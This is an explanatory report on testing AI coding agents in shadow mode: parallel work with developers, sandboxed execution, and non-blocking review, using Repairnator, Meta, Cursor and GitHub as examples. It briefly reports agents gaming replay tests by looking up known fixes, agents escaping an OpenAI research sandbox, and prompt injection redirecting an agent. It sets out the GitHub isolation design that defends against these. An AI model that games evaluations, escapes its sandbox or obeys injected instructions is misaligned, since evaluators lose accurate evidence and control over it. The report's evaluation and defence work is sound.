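# Shadow-mode deployment of AI coding agents: parallel work, sandboxed execution and non-blocking review

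## What is shadow-mode deployment of a coding agent?

Shadow-mode deployment tests an AI coding agent on an organisation's real programming work without letting the agent's output affect the live codebase or the product. A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next, until it judges the task done. In shadow mode, the agent works on the same tasks as the human developers and produces complete solutions. The organisation keeps these solutions, compares them with what its developers did, and uses the record to decide whether the agent may do more on its own.

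### One bug, from report to release

Suppose a customer of an online shop complains that the checkout took the same discount off twice. Support staff open a ticket, an entry in the team's list of work, and a developer takes it. She makes her own copy of the codebase, finds and corrects the faulty lines, and adds a test that fails if the discount applies twice. Then she opens a pull request, which submits her change for checking before it joins the shared codebase. This automatically starts continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds the software with her change and runs the tests. In code review, a colleague reads the change and asks for corrections. In many teams this review is blocking, so the change goes no further until someone approves it. After approval, the developer merges the change into the shared codebase, and the next release carries it to the live servers, called production.

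The checks before release are meant to catch changes that would cause incidents. Most of Google's incidents start with a push of new software or configuration, according to *Canarying Releases*, the company's chapter on how it releases code.

A coding agent can do much of the developer's part of this routine. It reads the ticket, searches the code, edits it and runs the tests, and if a test fails it reads the error and tries again. In June 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of Agentic Workflows. A team writes instructions in ordinary language, and agents sort incoming issues, analyse CI failures and update documentation. In normal use, the results go into the team's real queue. In GitHub's example, developers arrive in the morning to find issues already labelled and two new pull requests awaiting review.

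In shadow mode, the developer takes the ticket for the discount bug as before. The agent receives copies of the ticket and the code as they stood at that moment, works in an isolated environment, and leaves behind a patch (a set of edited lines), its test results and a log of its commands. Colleagues can open the patch, but nobody merges it. A day later, the developer's fix is in production and the agent's patch is on file.

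### Three separable parts

Shadow-mode deployment of a coding agent combines parallel work, sandboxed execution and non-blocking review. Parallel work means that the agent attempts tasks that human developers are also doing, so the organisation can compare the agent's work with theirs. Sandboxed execution means that the agent's code runs in an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials it can reach. Non-blocking review means that people may look at the agent's output or skip it, and no work waits for them.

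A team can have one of these without the others. Repairnator, a program-repair bot, worked in parallel with human developers on the same failed builds, but its output was live because it sent them its patches as real pull requests. An April slide deck from GitHub (2026) lists isolated sandboxes with scoped permissions and network control among the features of Agentic Workflows, yet those workflows can still open pull requests on a live repository (the store that holds a project's code and its history). A team can also use non-blocking review without an agent, by letting its developers merge small changes immediately and reviewing them afterwards.

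The combination matters because each part makes up for a weakness in another. Review can safely be optional as long as the agent's changes cannot ship. Without isolation, the agent could ship code that nobody has read. An isolated agent is safe enough without a human working on the same ticket, but the organisation then has no ready benchmark for the agent's output.

An organisation runs a coding agent in shadow mode to gather evidence before granting it any autonomy. *Safe Rollout*, GitHub's guide for teams that use Agentic Workflows, treats the central question as whether a team trusts a workflow enough to let it act on the live system, and recommends moving from reports to live writes in steps. GitHub distinguishes staged mode from shadow evaluation, but this report counts both as shadow mode because neither touches production. In staged mode, according to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the workflow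 runs in full but produces a preview of each issue, comment or pull request instead of creating it. A shadow evaluation performs the writes on a disposable target, such as a spare repository. A team uses staged mode when it doubts the agent's judgement. It needs a shadow evaluation when it is also unsure whether the writes will work properly, for instance whether permissions hold or whether two simultaneous runs create duplicates.

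### Where the idea comes from

Organisations replacing a computer system have long run the old and new systems side by side for a while, a method some writers call parallel running and others shadow-running. A publisher moving its accounts to a new program, for example, would enter every invoice in both systems and compare the books. The old system remained the main system, with its records available if the new one failed, until the new one met the agreed criteria and the firm switched the old one off. The method is cautious and expensive, because staff do everything twice.

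Software engineers later automated the comparison. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) introduced a code library that grew out of a rewrite of GitHub's permissions code, which controls who may see which repository. An engineer wraps the old code (the control) and the new code (the candidate) in an experiment. Each time a user's request reaches that point, the library runs both in random order, records their results and running times, and returns only the control's result. If the candidate crashes, the library logs the error without affecting the user. GitHub's sample record shows why the comparison is useful, since the old code refused a user access to a repository and the new code granted it. Engineers investigate each mismatch, correct its cause, and repeat until no mismatches remain. The fault is usually in the new code, but sometimes it is in the old code or the data.

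GitHub used live requests even though it already had tests, because a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of. Old systems accumulate bad data that test writers don't know about, and users come to rely on how the software handles it. The same reasoning applies to agents, since real tickets are vague, contradict each other, and sometimes describe the wrong fault.

Machine-learning teams use the same arrangement for models. AWS's *Introducing Amazon SageMaker support for shadow testing* (2022) announced it as a built-in feature of SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform. According to AWS's *Shadow tests*, the platform sends a copy of each live request to the new model, returns only the production model's response to the application, and either discards the new model's response or logs it for later comparison. AWS recommends the feature to customers who want to check a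 new model's speed and error rate before deciding whether to promote it. These metrics measure how well the service runs and don't assess the quality of the model's answers.

Carmakers have applied the same idea to driving software. Electrek (2017) reported that in January 2017 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company was sending its Autopilot software to all cars with its new hardware "in non-actuating mode to assess reliability". The software would begin to steer and brake by the end of the week if the results looked good, so the shadow run was a condition for release, though a very short one. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla described "shadow mode" as features that run in the background without operating the car's controls, so that the company can compare them with its existing Autopilot and with how people actually drive. Tesla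 later put automatic emergency braking into the same mode on cars with revised hardware. A spokesperson told Electrek that the feature would record how it would have performed but take no action. These accounts all come from Tesla, so they show what the company meant by the term but are not evidence of how well the method predicted failures.

Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, developed an academic version of shadow mode in which a human, or an older automated system, drives a real car while software simulates a virtual automated car. The virtual car receives the real sensor readings and makes its own decisions at the same time as the driver, but has no connection to the steering or brakes. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) explains how engineers use the result. The system compares the virtual car's path with the human's and passes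 the scene on as potentially critical if their positions differ by more than a set threshold.

### What changes when the shadowed system is an agent

A permissions check gives one answer, and when the library records the candidate's answer, the next request is unaffected. Shadow testing is harder for a system that acts in many steps, as Wang's virtual car shows. If the virtual car brakes where the human driver did not, the sensors from then on report the view from the real car, which is no longer where the virtual car would be. Wang dealt with this by converting the coordinates and setting a lifetime and a "birth cycle" for the virtual cars. Engineers call a test open-loop if the system's outputs do not affect its later inputs. Practitioners who contributed to *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) objected that open-loop tests make it hard to measure how far a perception error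 would spread to the components that depend on it.

A coding agent avoids part of this problem because, within a single ticket, it can run the tests on its own edits in the sandbox and continue from the real results. The problem remains across tickets. The reviewer's objections go to the human developer, and later tickets start from a codebase that contains the developer's fix instead of the agent's. An organisation can restart the agent from the current code for each ticket, much as Wang's method starts new virtual cars. This shows how the agent handles single tickets, but fairly little about what the codebase would look like after six months of the agent's changes.

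Side effects are another difficulty. GitHub used Scientist only on operations that read data, because a candidate that writes to the same database as the control can corrupt what real users see. A coding agent can't work under that restriction, since most of its work is writing files, installing packages and running programs, so a sandbox has to keep its side effects away from real systems. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI*, a personal blog post from March 2026, advises teams to let the agent plan and make all its tool calls, but to point those tools at mock or read-only services.

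The comparison also gets harder, and this is probably the larger change. With Scientist, success means no mismatches. But two good fixes for the discount bug may not share a single line. The developer might correct the function that computes the total, while the agent stops the checkout form from submitting the code twice. Both fixes may be right, or only one, and the faulty one may be the developer's, so a mismatch between them is almost useless as a sign of error. Scientist lets engineers define what counts as a match (InfoQ, 2016), and the driving researchers allow a tolerance in metres, but no one has an equally simple measure of distance between two patches. Advice written for simpler systems therefore applies poorly to coding agents. tianpan.co's *Shadow to Autopilot*, another personal blog post from 2026, recommends tracking how often the model disagrees with production. That suits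 a model that approves or declines payments, but with a patch, a person or a tool has to work out whether the code is correct.

### Assistants, benchmarks and canary releases

Shadow mode differs from an assistant that offers suggestions mainly in what happens to the output. When a developer accepts an assistant's suggestion, it ships. tianpan.co calls this arrangement advisory mode, where the model has influence but no authority, whereas in shadow mode its predictions never reach users. A coding agent also differs from an assistant in the work it does. *GitHub Agentic Workflows*, a slide deck by the GitHub users pelikhan, dsyme and colleagues, distinguishes Copilot, which has assisted developers in the editor since 2021, from the coding agent of 2025, which acts on tasks.

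Non-blocking review can conflict with that definition. If the developer reads the agent's patch before she has finished her own, she may borrow from it, and the agent is then acting as an assistant. The comparison is also weaker because her fix is no longer independent evidence of what a human would have done. Showing her the patch only after she has submitted her own avoids both problems but makes the patch less useful to her.

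An offline benchmark is a fixed set of recorded tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes bug reports from open-source projects and uses tests to decide whether a model's fix works. Anyone can rerun the benchmark and compare models on identical tasks, which no shadow run offers. But the tasks come from other people's code, and published problems can end up in the training data for new models, whereas a ticket filed this morning in a private codebase has not been used for training. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* similarly treats benchmark scores as a rough indication that omits a team's own tools, permissions and business rules. The post recommends replaying recorded tasks first, then copying live requests to the agent with side effects suppressed, and then doing a canary release. This shows how practitioners use the term "shadow mode" in 2026, but neither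 blog offers data to show that the sequence works, and tianpan.co's post gives no sources for its company anecdotes.

A canary release reaches real users. *Canary Release* (2014) defines it as rolling out a new version to a small subset of users before everyone gets it, and Google adds that the exposure is limited in time and ends in an evaluation. In Google's worked example, a defective version fails 20% of requests. If that version receives 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. The damage is small, but it affects real customers. An organisation could canary a coding agent either by releasing the agent's merged code to a few users or by letting the agent merge on a few kinds of ticket.

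Despite that risk, a canary can show how users respond to the change. *Dark Launching* (2020), which describes the related practice of running a new feature's back-end code in production while hiding its results, recommends a canary for anything that depends on a user's choice. The agent's fix for the discount bug might pass every test and still confuse shoppers at the checkout, and shadow running would not reveal this. The same article warns that some engineers now say "dark launch" when they mean a canary release, so a team that reports a successful trial should say whether it could have affected any customers.

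## How does an agent work on the same tasks as human developers?

In a parallel run, the event that gives a developer a task also starts the agent. For the discount bug, that event is a new ticket. A failed build can also start the agent, and it provides a way to check the fix, since at least one failing test should then pass. At Meta, a bot looks for tests that fail in merged code, tries to find the change that broke them, and opens a task for the engineer responsible. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait et al., 2025) reports that opening the task also starts a coding agent in the background.

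The program-repair bot Repairnator instead checked for new failures at intervals, mostly every four hours during 2017. *How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* (Urli, Yu and colleagues, 2018) recommends having the CI server call the bot as soon as a build fails. A bot that starts four hours late may find that the developer has already fixed the bug.

The agent also needs the code exactly as the developer found it. Git, the system most teams use to track changes, gives each saved state of the code (a commit) an identifier, so the agent can usually fetch the right commit. But a CI server may combine a pull request's proposed change with the main codebase before testing it, so Repairnator had to repeat that step to get the same code.

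Even identical code can behave differently on another machine. Repairnator reproduced only 31% of the failures it looked at. In 37% of cases the project would not compile on the researchers' machines, for instance because it needed a particular version of Java, and in another 18% the failure did not appear. A company working on its own code will probably do much better than outsiders handling 1,609 unfamiliar projects. It should still count the tasks it could not set up, or its record will cover only those that are easy to reproduce.

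### Keeping the two solutions apart

In a live run, the agent starts before the developer has written a fix, so it cannot copy one. It could do so within hours, once she uploads her work in progress or explains the cause in a comment on the ticket. The agent therefore has to work from frozen copies of the code and the ticket, with no access to the live versions.

The risk is greater in a replay, where the agent attempts a task that a human finished earlier. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent with an early-2025 model attempt 18 issues that the maintainers of two open-source projects had already resolved (*Research Update*, 2025). METR gave the agent the code from just before the human's change and hid the human's tests. In several runs the agent found the human's pull request on GitHub anyway, and METR excluded those runs.

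Newer models seem to look up known fixes more often. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which makes coding tools, audited agents working on public benchmarks. In many successful runs, the agent had looked up the known fix on the web or in the repository's history. Scores fell once Cursor removed the history and blocked network access except for package downloads. Using private code does not prevent this by itself. Superconductor, a vendor, had agents redo merged work from its own codebase and found that some had located the original change in the repository.

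Developers use old commits to find out why a line of code exists, and a replay with the whole history removed denies the agent that information. A live run is a more realistic test because it can leave the history in place and withhold only what came after the ticket.

Keeping the agent's patch from the developer until she has submitted her own matters just as much. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) illustrates this with security analysts, who closed tickets with an agent's draft report in front of them. It measured how many words each draft shared with the analyst's final report. The median similarity was 99.6% where analysts had used the text verbatim, which shows that they adopted the draft but not whether they would have reached the same conclusion alone. The median was still 51.3% where they had not used the text, so a similarity score also needs a baseline. The study covered security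 reports, not code, but a team running a coding agent can guard against the same effect by logging who opened each patch and when, and excluding pairs where the developer saw the agent's patch before submitting hers.

### What to save and when to compare

GitHub's *CorrectionOps* is a pattern for comparing an agent's decisions with those that humans make afterwards. One of its design rules is to save the agent's prediction when the agent makes it, rather than reconstruct it from logs later. This record, called a prediction snapshot, contains an identifier for the item, the predicted action, the version of the agent's instructions and a timestamp. A log may contain several abandoned ideas, and someone reconstructing the prediction who already knows the developer's answer could easily pick the idea closest to it.

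For a coding agent, the snapshot would need to include the final patch, the starting commit, the model version and the test results. It should also include the cost of the run. MerciYanis, a software company that ran agents on its backlog, logged the dollar cost of every run and the number of tokens used (the units of text that models process and providers charge for).

GitHub also recommends recording the provenance of each later correction: whether a person or a program made it, whether it was manual or automatic, whether its source is trusted, and which repository it came from. If an agent labels an issue as a bug, a script changes the label overnight, and the team counts that change as a human correction, the team is grading the agent against another program.

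GitHub's first rule is that production events are authoritative. If the agent's patch works in a spare repository but the shop's developers close the ticket because the double discount was intended, the record should reflect the developers' decision. One layout GitHub suggests uses three repositories. The production repository holds the real events and human decisions, an operations repository holds the predictions and reports, and a temporary shadow repository receives the agent's trial writes. A small program passes facts from production to operations without evaluating them.

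In GitHub's example, the comparison runs once a week. Ordinary code first lists the differences between predictions and later decisions, then a model summarises the patterns. An earlier version of GitHub's *CorrectionOps* warns against using the agent to reconstruct the history of events or infer provenance after the fact. That seems right, because the agent would be helping to produce the evidence used to evaluate it.

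GitHub designed the pattern for tasks such as labelling, routing and moderation, and gives no results from teams that have used it. When a person changes a label, the correction is obvious, but a developer who fixes the discount bug without seeing the agent's patch has not corrected that patch. The rules therefore cover how to keep the record but not how to score the two patches.

The timing of the comparison also matters. The developer's merged fix includes the changes her reviewer requested, while the agent's patch has had no review feedback. It would be fairer to compare the agent's patch with her first submission, and to look at both again some weeks later, when any bugs in the merged version have had time to appear.

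### Paired tasks and backlog tasks

When an agent and a human developer do the same task, the team can compare their solutions, but it pays for two and ships only one. Another option is to give the agent backlog tasks that nobody else is doing. The team may later merge the agent's stored patches, but it has no human solutions to compare them with.

MerciYanis tried to fill that gap with estimates. It ran agents on most of its active backlog for several weeks and asked a senior and a junior engineer how long each ticket would take them. It kept the two estimates separate to compare the agent with each engineer. Such estimates help a manager decide whether a run was worth its cost, but they are guesses, and they don't show what code the engineer would have written or which problems she would have noticed while working.

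A second solution can reveal such omissions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared an agent's answers with a human expert's on 192 customer-support tickets, using language models as judges and hiding which answer came from whom. The judges preferred the agent's answer in 78.1% of pairs, but length distorted that result, because the agent's answer won whenever it was more than twice as long. The coverage figures are more informative. The agent made a correct and important point that the human had left out in 91.1% of pairs, and the human made one that the agent had left out in 83.9%. The human's extra points were typically about permissions, escalations or the current state of a system, none of which was in the documentation. Someone reading only the agent's answers could easily have failed to notice that anything was missing. A coding agent may also miss things that only the developers know, such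 as that another team is about to replace the checkout.

Replaying tasks that developers have already finished is a cheaper way to pair human and agent work, because the organisation has already paid for the human's part. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave an agent 178 bugs that Google had already fixed. They chose fixes from June to August 2024, partly so that the model would not have seen the answers in training. With 20 attempts per bug, the agent produced at least one patch that passed the tests for 25.6% of the bugs reported by people. For 17.9% of these bugs, at least one patch was equivalent to the human's fix.

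However, those bugs were not a representative sample of Google's queue, because the researchers left out bugs with fixes of 150 lines or more, reports with screenshots, and bugs without a suitable test. A live run has to take tickets without this filtering. Replays can also cover whole projects. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), an agent redid a finished project in which a human engineer had worked out a customer's requirements and delivered a system that turns ordinary questions into database queries.

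Developers who work without AI are also becoming harder to find for comparison. In August 2025, METR began an experiment on how AI tools affect developers' productivity. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR concluded that the results were unreliable (METR, 2026). A company running an agent in shadow mode today is therefore likely to compare it with developers who use AI themselves. This is a realistic benchmark because it reflects how developers now work. But if the developer's assistant and the agent run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes, so agreement between the developer's work and the agent's is weaker evidence that either is right.

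During the trial, a team could assign a random sample of tickets to both a developer and the agent, and let the agent work through the backlog the rest of the time. The sample should be random because a manager who picks the tickets will probably pick ones that look suitable for an agent.

### Repairnator, 2017 to 2018

Repairnator is the best documented early case of a bot working on the same live tasks as human developers. Researchers in France and Sweden built it to find out whether a program could repair bugs before people did. It used three existing repair tools rather than a language model. These tools search for small edits that make failing tests pass. One of them, Nopol, changes the conditions in "if" statements or adds missing ones.

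After a pilot in January 2017, the bot ran until the end of the year on a fixed list of open-source Java projects. It analysed 11,523 builds with test failures, reproduced 3,551 of them, and found patches for 15. It found hundreds of alternative patches for some builds, and more than 1,300 patches in total.

None of those patches was useful to developers. Urli and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where a patch passes the tests without fixing the underlying fault. In one case the bot replaced a check for a missing value with a check that an object was equal to itself. The new check was always true, so the function stopped immediately whatever its input, and the tests passed. *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly different reason, which is that the patches either came too late or were of low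 quality.

The 2017 run was close to shadow mode in practice because the team archived the patches and sent none to developers. The researchers had planned to propose good patches but didn't get any.

From January to June 2018, Repairnator monitored builds in real time and launched new repair attempts every minute. Its first success came on 12 January. A build of GeoWebCache, a mapping project, started at 12:28 pm and failed two minutes later. The bot detected the failure at 1:08 pm and had a patch by 1:18 pm. A member of the research team approved the patch at 1:35 pm, and the project's developer merged it at 2:10 pm with the comment "Weird, I thought I already fixed this... maybe I did in some other place."

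The researchers present this as a race that the bot won. They describe the developer and the bot as learning of each failure at the same moment, although in this case the bot started about 40 minutes late. The comment raises a bigger doubt about whether this was a race, because a developer who believed the bug was already fixed was probably not working on it. A failed build gives the developer and the bot the same starting point, but it doesn't prove that a developer is working on the fix, so a team that wants paired tasks has to confirm that someone has taken the ticket.

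The developers also never saw the bot's unfiltered output. Urli and colleagues describe a procedure in which the bot emailed each patch to an analyst on the research team. She first checked whether a contributor had already proposed a fix. If not, she tested whether the patch worked and looked for overfitting before sending it on. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) gives the totals for 2018. The bot processed 6,173 failures and drafted 102 patches, the team proposed 12, and developers merged five. Of the other seven, some got no answer, and for the rest the project's owner asked for changes that the bot couldn't make. Five out of 12 is a respectable acceptance rate, but it reflects the analyst's screening as well as the bot's patches. Fewer than one in a thousand of the failures that the bot processed led to a merged patch.

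The developers who reviewed the patches did not know that a program had written them. The researchers submitted them under the name Luc Esape, a made-up software engineer in their laboratory, whose profile had a picture and made him look like an eager junior developer. They did this because, in an earlier experiment with two identical bots that answered programming questions, developers trusted the one presented as human more than the one presented as a bot. The researchers argued that reviewers who knew the truth might have set a higher bar, so the disguise was necessary to test whether the patches were as good as a human's. They later disclosed on each of Luc's pull requests that he was a bot.

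The disguise removed one bias from the experiment, but it also meant that volunteers spent time on a study they hadn't agreed to join, and disclosure afterwards couldn't undo that. It also caused a practical problem when the bot sent a patch to Ditto, an Eclipse Foundation project, and a developer replied that contributors must first sign a licence agreement. The researchers did not know who could properly sign for a bot, or who owned its work. Provenance records of the kind GitHub now recommends can also miss a disguised bot. GitHub's sample code classifies an account as human unless its name carries a bot tag, so it would have recorded Luc Esape as human.

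An organisation can get the same benefit without deceiving its reviewers if it tells them that some patches come from an agent and some from colleagues, but not which are which. This is even easier in shadow mode, because nobody has to decide whether to merge the agent's patch.

### Meta's agent, 2025

The closest published counterpart that uses a language model is probably the Meta agent that starts whenever a test failure becomes an engineer's task. Its patch has to make the failing test pass, meet a quality standard judged by a second model, and pass CI before the system sends it to the team that owns the test. Between February and April 2025, the agent published 1,589 patches. Engineers reviewed 1,285 and merged 405, about a quarter of those published.

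Engineers saw the patches and could merge them, so this was not shadow mode. But the reviewers' comments show that people and the agent were often working on the same failure. Maddila and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 comments by theme, and 47 fell under "test already fixed", a group that also includes complaints about tests that pass and fail at random. Duplication also happened the other way around, when one engineer started debugging a failure and then discovered that the agent's fix was already in the codebase.

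Meta responded with a rule that withholds the agent's patch if a human has already attached a change to the task. The rule makes sense for a tool meant to save engineers' time. A team gathering evidence would want both fixes, because it can compare the agent's work with a human's only on tasks that both have solved. In shadow mode, it could keep both without bothering anyone.

Another 19 comments were about patches that were only partly right. Engineers often found these useful because a patch in the correct file showed them where to look, and some built their own fix on top of it. That is a good result for an assistant, but it leaves the team without an independent fix for comparison.

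## How is the agent's code run without affecting anything real?

A coding agent has to run code because its first attempt is often wrong, and an agent that could only write text would submit that attempt uncorrected. Suppose the agent tries to fix the discount bug by calling a function that doesn't exist. The compiler reports the unknown name, and the agent searches the codebase for the right one. Then a test fails because the new total is a penny too low, so the agent corrects the rounding and runs the test again.

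In *Iterating with shadow workspaces* (2024), Lunnemark, an engineer at Cursor, compares an agent without a development environment to an engineer who has to write a complete change in a Google Doc from a few pasted files. He considered lints (automatic warnings about probable mistakes in code) one of the most effective ways to improve a model's code without changing the model, though he gave no measurements. Cursor has kept to this view, and *What we've learned building cloud agents* (Ma, 2026) calls the development environment the biggest single factor in what the company's agents produce. A shadow trial that didn't let the agent run anything would therefore underrate the agent.

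Running code also lets the agent affect real systems before anyone merges its patch. A test run for the discount bug writes build files and logs to the disk. It starts processes, such as a local copy of the shop's web server, which can take the network port that the developer's own copy needs. It may download packages, read the database password from a settings file, and call outside services that charge cards or send receipts. If a receipt goes to a real customer, the run has affected the product even though nobody has merged the patch. A sandbox therefore has to control files, processes, network access, credentials and outside services, and a tool that isolates one of these may not isolate the others.

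### Cursor's shadow workspace

In 2024 Cursor added an optional feature called the shadow workspace, which let a model try out edits in the background while the user kept typing. The finished edits went to the user, so this was not shadow mode, but Lunnemark's account of it explains in detail why it is hard to isolate two workers on one codebase from each other.

Cursor is a code editor derived from Microsoft's VS Code. It gets its warnings from a language server, a background program that analyses the open files. The team's first idea, which took six lines of code, was to copy the file in memory, apply the model's edit to the copy, wait two seconds and collect the warnings. This left the user's file untouched, but the copy went to the same language server the user was using. When a user searched for every use of a function, the results included the copy. In Go, where the files of a package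 share one set of names, the server reported that each function existed twice. In Rust, which ignores files that no other file imports, the server found no errors, so the model got no feedback.

The team then gave the model a second, hidden editor window with its own language server. The visible window passed each edit to the hidden one, and the warnings came back to the model. This worked for most languages, and one person built it in a week. It roughly doubled memory use, so Cursor ran fewer extensions in the hidden window and closed it after 15 minutes without activity. A separate window for every model would have used too much memory, but several models could share one by taking turns, because pausing a model does not affect its work. The window loaded the first model's edit, returned the warnings, and reset before doing the same for the second.

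The hidden window could check code but not run it, because the model's edits stayed in memory and a program has to be on disk to run. The model therefore needed a separate folder, but copying the user's folder was far too slow. The copy has to include installed packages and build files, which can be huge even for a medium-sized project. Cursor wanted a fresh copy before each request, and copying its own codebase took 45 seconds even with a method that duplicates data only when one side changes it. Hard links, which give one stored file two names, are quicker. But a program that changes the file under one name changes it under the other too, so the model's test run could have damaged the user's real files.

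Lunnemark's preferred solution was a folder proxy, a second folder that looks identical to the user's but holds all changes in memory. If the model edits the checkout file there, the proxy stores the new version in a table in memory and doesn't write to the disk. When the tests read the checkout file, the proxy returns the edited version. For any file not in the table, it returns the user's original. Clearing the table takes no time and lets the next model start without the previous one's edits.

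Lunnemark published a toy version of the proxy for Linux, which already lets an ordinary program handle requests to read and write files. Most of Cursor's users had macOS or Windows, which had no built-in equivalent. To install one on recent Macs, users would have had to restart in recovery mode and lower their security settings, which Cursor couldn't ask them to do. The proxy would also have isolated only files. He left network isolation as an open question, gave the example of a test that involves three separate services, and thought the solution might look more like a virtual machine.

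### Worktrees and cloud agents

Cursor has since removed the shadow workspace. According to a reply in the company's forum thread *Is cursor shadow workspace still available?*, the agent now checks for warnings itself after an edit, and isolated background work has moved to git worktrees and cloud agents.

Anthropic defines a git worktree as a separate working directory that has its own files and branch (a separate line of changes) but shares the repository's history with the main copy. The developer can edit the checkout file in her directory while the agent edits its own copy in another. Cursor also gives each task its own installed packages, and OpenAI's *Worktrees* describes a similar arrangement for the company's coding agent, Codex.

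Setting up a worktree also takes time, but the delay matters less than it did in 2024. Lunnemark was designing for models that wrote single functions while the user worked, and such a model might need a new folder every few seconds. An agent that spends half an hour on a ticket needs only one folder for the whole task.

A worktree on the developer's own machine is weak protection for shadow mode. It separates edits, but a program the agent starts there normally runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read her passwords and use her network connection. The worktree also shares the repository's history, so the agent can find the developer's fix as soon as she commits it, which is a problem when comparing their work.

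A cloud agent works on a separate computer, so it cannot slow down the developer's laptop or read the files on it. Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* describes isolated machines running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, each with copies of the repositories and the tools that the agent needs. Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), the notice for a talk by two Cursor engineers, gives practical reasons for moving agents off laptops, where they compete for resources, cannot verify their own work, and are limited to one or two tasks at a time.

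Cursor now relies heavily on this arrangement. Hogan and Saripalli, in *How we set up our cloud agent environment*, report that cloud agents wrote about one in ten of the pull requests merged into Cursor's main codebase in December and more than half by July 2026. These figures come from the vendor and count merged work, which is the opposite of shadow mode, but they show that agents can do everyday work on separate machines.

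### Containers and virtual machines

A company that runs agents on its own servers has to separate them from each other and from the server, usually with containers or virtual machines. The two differ mainly in whether agents share the server's kernel, the core of an operating system that controls memory, files and devices.

A container is a group of processes with its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. All containers on a server use the same kernel. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer and runs its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the physical hardware among the virtual machines.

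| | Git worktree | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates | Working files and branch | Files, processes and network connections | The whole operating system, including the kernel |
| Still shares | Repository history, the computer and the user's permissions | The server's kernel | The physical hardware and the hypervisor |
| Main cost | Disk space and time to install packages | Little extra memory, fast to start | Memory for another operating system, slower to start |

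The main argument against relying on containers alone is that they share a kernel. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* warns that an agent that breaks through to the kernel could reach the files, credentials and network connections of every other container on the server. Cognition sells a cloud agent, Devin, so it has an interest in making containers look inadequate. But OpenAI also tightened its isolation in July 2026, after agents escaped from one of its research environments. It required all work there to run in micro VMs, which are small virtual machines that start faster than full ones.

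The choice depends partly on who wrote the material the agent will read. A container may be enough for an agent that works on one trusted codebase, on a server that holds nothing else. An agent that reads bug reports from the public needs more protection, because a stranger can put instructions in a report. A system can also run containers inside a virtual machine, as GitHub does.

### GitHub's design, followed through one pull request

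GitHub Agentic Workflows has one of the most fully documented designs for keeping an agent away from the write path, the permissions and steps through which a change reaches a real system. GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and misuse the legitimate ones. Even an agent that isn't malicious can do this because of a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report, and the agent follows them.

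The workflows run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for CI and other automated jobs. By default, the steps in an Actions job aren't isolated from each other and have access to the same passwords. That works for ordinary scripts, which do the same thing every time, but a misled agent could find a password and post it in a public comment. GitHub therefore runs the agent without write access to GitHub and uses a separate job to write there.

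Suppose a team wants the agent to attempt a fix for every new bug report. When the report about the double discount arrives, a virtual machine starts and runs the agent in a container. The agent's token lets it read the repository but not change it. The agent also has read-only access to the machine's installed programs. Empty temporary folders cover selected locations, so the agent can't find anything sensitive there, and what it writes there doesn't change the machine's own files. This setup is close to the folder proxy that Lunnemark wanted, and it means GitHub doesn't have to install every compiler a second time.

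The agent edits the checkout code in its workspace and runs the tests. If it needs a package from the internet, the request passes through a firewall that allows only the addresses on the workflow's list. Requests to the language model go through a proxy in another container. The proxy holds the access key, so the key never enters the agent's container. A third container, the gateway, likewise holds the passwords for the agent's other tools.

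When the tests pass, the agent calls a tool named create_pull_request. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the tool checks the format of the request and appends it to a file without opening a pull request. The agent receives an identifier, which confirms only that the request was recorded.

When the agent has finished, GitHub stores the file and a second job picks it up. This job can open pull requests but has no direct contact with the agent. It checks that the team has allowed pull requests in this workflow and that the agent hasn't exceeded its pull request limit, which is one per run by default, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. It also removes unwanted links and anything that looks like a password. GitHub says a separate threat-detection job scans the proposed change before any of it takes effect. If a check fails, the second job rejects the request.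 Otherwise it opens the pull request and adds a note identifying the workflow and the run.

A successful prompt injection therefore gives an attacker control of an agent that can only read the repository and ask for one pull request, which greatly reduces the possible damage. But none of the checks tests whether the discount fix is correct, and according to the specification, an agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. The separation also doesn't guarantee that a person will look at the result, because GitHub offers an experimental output type that merges a pull request automatically once it meets the team's conditions. *Under the hood* explains the design but reports no attempts to break it, so it doesn't show how well the barriers work.

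### The same pull request in staged mode

In staged mode, the agent does the same work, but the second job writes a preview into the run's summary instead of opening the pull request. The preview shows the pull request's title, description and branch, along with a diff of the lines the agent would add and remove. Anyone on the team can read it, and nothing appears in the developers' queue.

Staged mode covers only the writes that the agent requests through this system, not what the agent's code does while it runs. If the firewall allows calls to the live payment service and the tests make one, that call is real even in staged mode. Staged mode therefore still needs an effective sandbox.

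The settings leave other gaps. A team can stage pull requests while leaving comments live, which is useful for a gradual introduction, but the comments reach developers, so the workflow as a whole is no longer in shadow mode. A team can also write its own output jobs, for instance to post a message in a chat channel. GitHub passes these jobs a signal that staged mode is on, but a job will still post its message unless the team's code checks for the signal. Even with no output settings, a workflow can create one real issue per run, because GitHub switches that output on by default. Someone setting up a shadow trial should check each output type separately.

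The preview also can't show whether the write would have succeeded. For example, the agent's branch might conflict with a protected one, and only a shadow evaluation would reveal that.

### How isolation changes the test

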